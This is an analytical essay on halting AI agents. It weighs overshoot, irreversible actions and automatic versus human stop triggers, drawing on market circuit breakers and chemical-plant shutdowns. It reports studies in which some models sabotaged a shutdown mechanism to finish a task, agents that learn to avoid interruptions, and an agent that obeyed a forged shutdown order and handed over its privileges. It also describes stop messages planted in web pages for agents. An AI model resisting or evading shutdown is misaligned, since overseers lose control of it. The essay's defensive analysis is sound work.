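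Malicious software keeps spreading after the agent that published it has stopped. Suppose an agent puts a harmful program in a public code library, where developers download it 200 times a minute. If the library removes the program after 15 minutes, 3,000 copies remain, and their owners have to find and delete each one, then work out what it did. The agent acted only once, so the overshoot is a single action even if the operator never stops the agent. *N* counts only what agents do, not what other people and programs then do with the result. Here, telling the library quickly matters more than halting the agent.

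Garcia-Molina and Salem give firing a missile as an example of a step that may have no counter-step. A crew can steer some missiles away in flight, as the American crew over Serbia did in 1999. After impact, a government can apologise and pay compensation, but like the second letter, this acknowledges the harm without reversing it.

### Why the irreversible share is hard to know

tianpan.co argues that engineers can classify every tool before an agent runs, because whether an action can be undone is a fixed property of the tool. This is good advice for the clearest cases. A tool that sends email to strangers will never be able to take one back, and it makes sense to label it accordingly. But a request to delete a storage volume is reversible when there is a backup elsewhere and may be irreversible when there isn't. The tool is identical in both cases.

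Reversible steps can also combine in less obvious ways than deleting a file and then its backup. Suppose an agent mistypes a customer's email address, which somebody can correct in seconds. Sending a password reset link is also routine, since it normally goes to the customer. But if the agent does both, it may give a stranger access to the customer's account, and correcting the address afterwards doesn't remove anything the stranger has copied. An agent with 50 tools can combine them in 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the order may matter too, so nobody can examine every combination by hand.

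The number of actions can also limit what can be undone. A shop that can process 500 refunds a day can reverse 15,000 charges within a 30-day deadline. If the overshoot is 60,000 charges, the shop will miss the deadline for 45,000 of them, even though any one of them would have been easy to refund.

An error in *q* matters as much as a proportionally equal error in the stop delay, *T*. In the starting case of 60,000 actions in a minute, an operator who estimates *q* at 1% expects 600 irreversible actions. If the true share is 5%, there will be 3,000, as many as a five-minute delay would produce at 1%. A stop drill measures *T* but provides little information about *q*. To estimate *q*, staff also have to try the repairs, such as restoring a database from its backup or reversing a batch of test payments. Even then, they will test only the combinations that somebody has thought of.

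## What a mistaken or abrupt stop costs

At first, Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the emergency stop buttons on its escalators. Perez recounts that officials feared pranksters would press them, and an emergency stop is sudden enough to make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. After a fatal escalator accident at its Somerville station in February 2026, Boston's authority also campaigned for riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

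Operators of AI agents face a similar tradeoff. A stop that is easy to trigger reduces the overshoot but mistakenly interrupts useful work more often. Much of the disagreement over whether a machine may order a halt without a person checking first is about how much harm those mistaken stops do.

### How much evidence to wait for

Suppose a monitoring program checks a healthy network once a second and wrongly detects trouble in 1% of its checks. If one bad reading triggers an alarm, the program raises about 860 false alarms a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row reduces that to about one every 12 days. At 1,000 actions a second, the extra two seconds let through 2,000 more actions, which may be worth accepting to avoid so many false alarms.

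But this assumes that the errors are independent. On the day of a big sale, a rush of customers might look like a runaway process for hours, so the third reading would be wrong for the same reason as the first. A person who knows about the sale can tell the difference, but takes longer.

Suppose an automatic trigger stops real trouble within one second, and a person takes ten minutes. The trigger also halts the network by mistake once a week, and the person does so once every 20 weeks. Each mistaken stop costs $10,000 in lost work. Real trouble happens once every 20 weeks and costs *L* dollars for each second it lasts.

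| Over 20 weeks | Automatic trigger | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken stops | 20 | 1 |
| Cost of mistaken stops | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of real trouble before the stop | *L* | 600*L* |

The two cost the same when 200,000 + *L* = 10,000 + 600*L*, which gives *L* = 190,000 / 599, or about $317 a second. If trouble costs more than that, the automatic trigger is the better choice.

Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second, so at these error rates an automatic trigger would have been better for it even if each mistaken stop had cost $5 million. In Pan's example, an agent wastes only $2.50 a second, so leaving the stop to a person would be better. If real trouble were ten times rarer and mistaken stops just as frequent, the break-even loss rate would rise tenfold, to about $3,170 a second. Rare disasters therefore justify an automatic trigger only if they are very expensive or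 mistaken stops are cheap.

The example also assumes that losses accrue at a constant rate. If the rate doubles every minute, as it might when agents keep starting other agents, a ten-minute delay costs far more, and the automatic trigger is better if losses start at about $2 a second or more. If all the harm happens in the first second, neither the automatic trigger nor the slower stop helps.

An early warning would make the choice easier, because people could check it before any harm was done. Perez cites a 2026 study, *SafetyDrift* by Dhodapkar and Pishori, in which a monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At ten seconds a step, that would give a person 37 seconds. But the detection rate alone doesn't show that such a monitor is useful, because a monitor that flagged every step would catch every violation.

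OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert before the flagged activity pauses. That delay makes sense only if mistaken halts are frequent, or disruptive compared with half an hour of trouble. OpenAI seems to expect mistaken halts to become less of a problem. Alex Goryachev (2026) quotes the company as working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### The halts of 24 August 2015

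On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down rule in American markets automatically paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. More than 1,000 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

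The main account of the fall is the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m., but by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price. A five-minute pause that began near the bottom could therefore keep a fund from trading during most of the rebound.

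Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. The rule applies to sharp rises as well as sharp falls, so it repeatedly halted trading while prices were returning to normal. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, also had narrow price bands of its own. SEC staff found that these bands limited how fast a fund could rebound after a halt and may have caused further delays, according to Financial Advisor. Trading in one fund paused 11 times, for a total of at least 55 minutes.

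The halts also made related investments harder to price. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't complete that trade if an exchange has halted one side of it. They also struggle to value the fund's holdings when some of those shares aren't trading on their home exchange. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists.

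Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also fell much further than the shares it holds, which had opened on time. The effects also reached options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price later. A commissioned study, the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), found that options on halted funds went longer without firm offers to buy and sell, even excluding the time when trading was halted.

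The same study compared three funds that all follow the S&P 500. One halted twice, and between its halts the gap between the prices to buy and to sell it grew to more than 250 times its usual size. In the other two, the gap grew to about six times its usual size. The halts may have caused this difference, but the halted fund may also have been in worse trouble to begin with. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds with the largest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds that lost the most standing orders to buy and sell were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest.

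While hundreds of securities paused, the market-wide breaker did not trip because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%, short of the required 7%. The index uses prices from each share's home exchange, so it still counted many New York shares at Friday's closing price. In trades elsewhere, the same shares were down 8%. An index based on those trades would probably have halted the whole market for 15 minutes, though the quick rebound makes it doubtful that the halt would have helped.

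Regulators and exchanges later reduced the number of needless halts without lengthening the wait before a halt. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* describes a new definition of the opening price, meant to prevent pauses that did not reflect extraordinary volatility. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017) explains another change, which put each security's home exchange in charge of reopening it to make repeated pauses less likely. Better measurement can therefore lower the error rate without adding to the overshoot, but regulators and exchanges made these improvements only after a day on which the rule had failed.

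### Rushing to beat a halt

A halt can also change behaviour before it happens. If traders expect the market to close, they may hurry to sell while they can, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Similarly, on the morning of the 1918 armistice, many gun crews kept firing until 11 a.m., some to use up shells they would otherwise have had to haul away.

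China's stock market appears to have had a magnet effect in January 2016. A new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would shut them out. Within four trading days, the index had hit each limit twice, the market had lost more than 10%, and regulators had suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, so this doesn't prove there was a magnet effect.

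Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. An MIT Sloan article describes a model in which fear of a halt makes some investors sell aggressively. Chen and his co-authors compared the model with trades in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Because they used the market's distance from its next limit, they could study ordinary days as well as the rare days when a circuit breaker tripped.

By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit. Both results may be right, because a trader who expects to be shut out for the rest of the day has much more reason to rush than one who would lose little by waiting out a short interruption.

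In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with an interest in defending exchanges' rules, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile just after trading reopened, but also encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most.

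Circuit breakers halted US stock trading on four days in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared that limit, as a magnet effect would predict. But it also quotes the New York Stock Exchange as saying that on three of the four days the market then stayed near the 7% mark for most of the day. On 16 March it later fell almost twice as far. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reports that nearly three decades of research have not settled whether circuit breakers help.

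AI agents could have their own reasons to avoid a halt. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. The tests were artificial, and Perez cautions that they show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. An agent that can see a stop coming might still rush its remaining steps or skip its checks. Exchanges publish the limits that trigger a halt so that everybody trades under the same rules, but an operator has no such duty to its agents and can hide its own limits from them.

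Frequent false alarms could make this worse for agents that keep learning while they work. Orseau and Armstrong, whose research Perez also summarises, showed that a program trained by reward can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. Some learning methods don't have this problem, so an operator who expects many mistaken stops has a reason to choose one.

### Stopping in the right order

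Even a justified stop can do harm if it is too abrupt. A chemical plant may hold material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps the material under control. Perez explains that cutting the power can start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, the accidents the stop was meant to prevent.

Engineers work out a plant's shutdown sequence in advance. If a measurement crosses a limit, automatic controls close valves in a set order until the plant reaches a safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers contain what the controls miss. Engineers commonly design these controls so that losing power or a signal also moves the process towards the safe state.

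A half-finished software change can be similarly dangerous. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that 40 servers use to reach a database. It changes the password in the database and then updates the servers one by one. If it is halted after 25 servers, the other 15 can no longer reach the database, and the services that depend on them fail. At Knight, halting the rollout after seven of the eight servers would have left the same mixture of old and new code as the technician's mistake did.

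Safety standards for machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An operator of agents could offer both kinds of stop. In a controlled stop, every agent stops taking new tasks and has ten seconds to finish or reverse its current step before it loses access. If 1,000 agents are working, this allows at most 1,000 more steps, while an immediate cut could leave up to 1,000 steps half done.

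The ten seconds give an agent that is stealing data or attacking another system more time to do it. It would be safer for ordinary software outside the agent to carry out the closing steps, and for the operator to immediately cut off any agent it suspects of an attack. But the operator would then have to work out what kind of problem it has before choosing how to stop the agent, which takes time.

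Plants also divide the decision to shut down between the people who see the danger and those who understand the process. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar rule for agents would let anyone who noticed trouble ask for a stop, and someone who knew which changes were half done would choose how to carry it out.

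A mistaken stop is occasionally useful. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in the controls that were supposed to shut a Saudi petrochemical plant down safely. It was designed to reprogram those controls, and Perez notes that people discovered it only because it shut the plant down by accident.

### Forged and indiscriminate stop orders

An agent that obeys every order to stop will also obey a false one. Perez retells a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger posed as an agent's owner and told it to shut down. The agent did so, and also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

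Requiring proof of identity would have prevented this, but a strict check can delay a genuine order in an emergency. The operator can avoid much of this tradeoff by limiting what a stop order can do. In this case, the deletion and the transfer of privileges did more lasting harm than the shutdown. If a stop order could only pause an agent, a forged one would waste some working time, and the operator could reserve its strictest checks for deleting data, changing who is in charge and restarting the agent.

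Messages meant to stop harmful agents can also stop legitimate ones. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested messages that a website can place in its pages to halt harmful agents that read them. The researchers also gave a legitimate agent 250 ordinary tasks on the same kinds of site. It completed about 79% of them without a stop message. With one, it completed from less than 1% to 48%, depending on the message.

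The message that stopped the most harmful agents, just over half of them, also left the legitimate agent almost unable to work. The least disruptive message stopped only about 6% of harmful agents. The test of ordinary tasks used one model and one run per message, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such messages only where harm is most likely, such as on pages for payments or account settings. If 5% of legitimate tasks pass through those pages, the messages can disrupt at most that 5%.

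### Narrower stops

The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which led the company to switch off two models for every user, shows how disruptive a broad stop can be. Perez reports that access came back in stages, and that worldwide service for Fable 5 resumed only on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic argued that the weakness behind the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

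A mistaken stop does more harm as more businesses build their work around the same few models. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a kill switch could cause economic harm if somebody triggers it "too aggressively or without clear standards". He advises companies to prepare alternative models for their most important work. These would reduce the harm from a mistaken stop, which would make a faster trigger easier to justify. But a runaway agent could also switch to an alternative model unless the stop covered that model too.

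The broadest stops are far more destructive. Michael Vermeer assessed extreme ways of halting an AI system that had escaped control, including disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He found it highly uncertain whether this would work, and judged that the damage to infrastructure and the risk of nuclear war would probably rule it out in all but the most extreme circumstances.

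Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account in an emergency. Narrower stops make mistakes cheaper. In the earlier example, if the trigger or the person halts only the ten agents out of 1,000 that seem to be misbehaving, a mistaken stop costs $100 instead of $10,000. The threshold at which the automatic trigger becomes the better choice then falls from $317 a second to about $3.

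A stop can also be limited in time. Suppose the automatic trigger pauses the whole network only until a person has checked it, and each mistaken pause costs $500. The person still wrongly confirms one full stop every 20 weeks. The 20 mistaken pauses in that period add $10,000 to the cost of relying on the person alone, which is worth it if real trouble costs more than about $17 a second.

But a narrow stop works only if it covers every agent involved. If the ten agents have already started others, or have written instructions that other agents will read, the unwanted activity will continue. The operator can stop those ten first and widen the stop if the activity hasn't ended within five seconds. At 1,000 unwanted actions a second, each failed attempt would allow 5,000 more. An operator that can't tell which agents are responsible has to stop them all and accept the full harm if the stop is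 a mistake.
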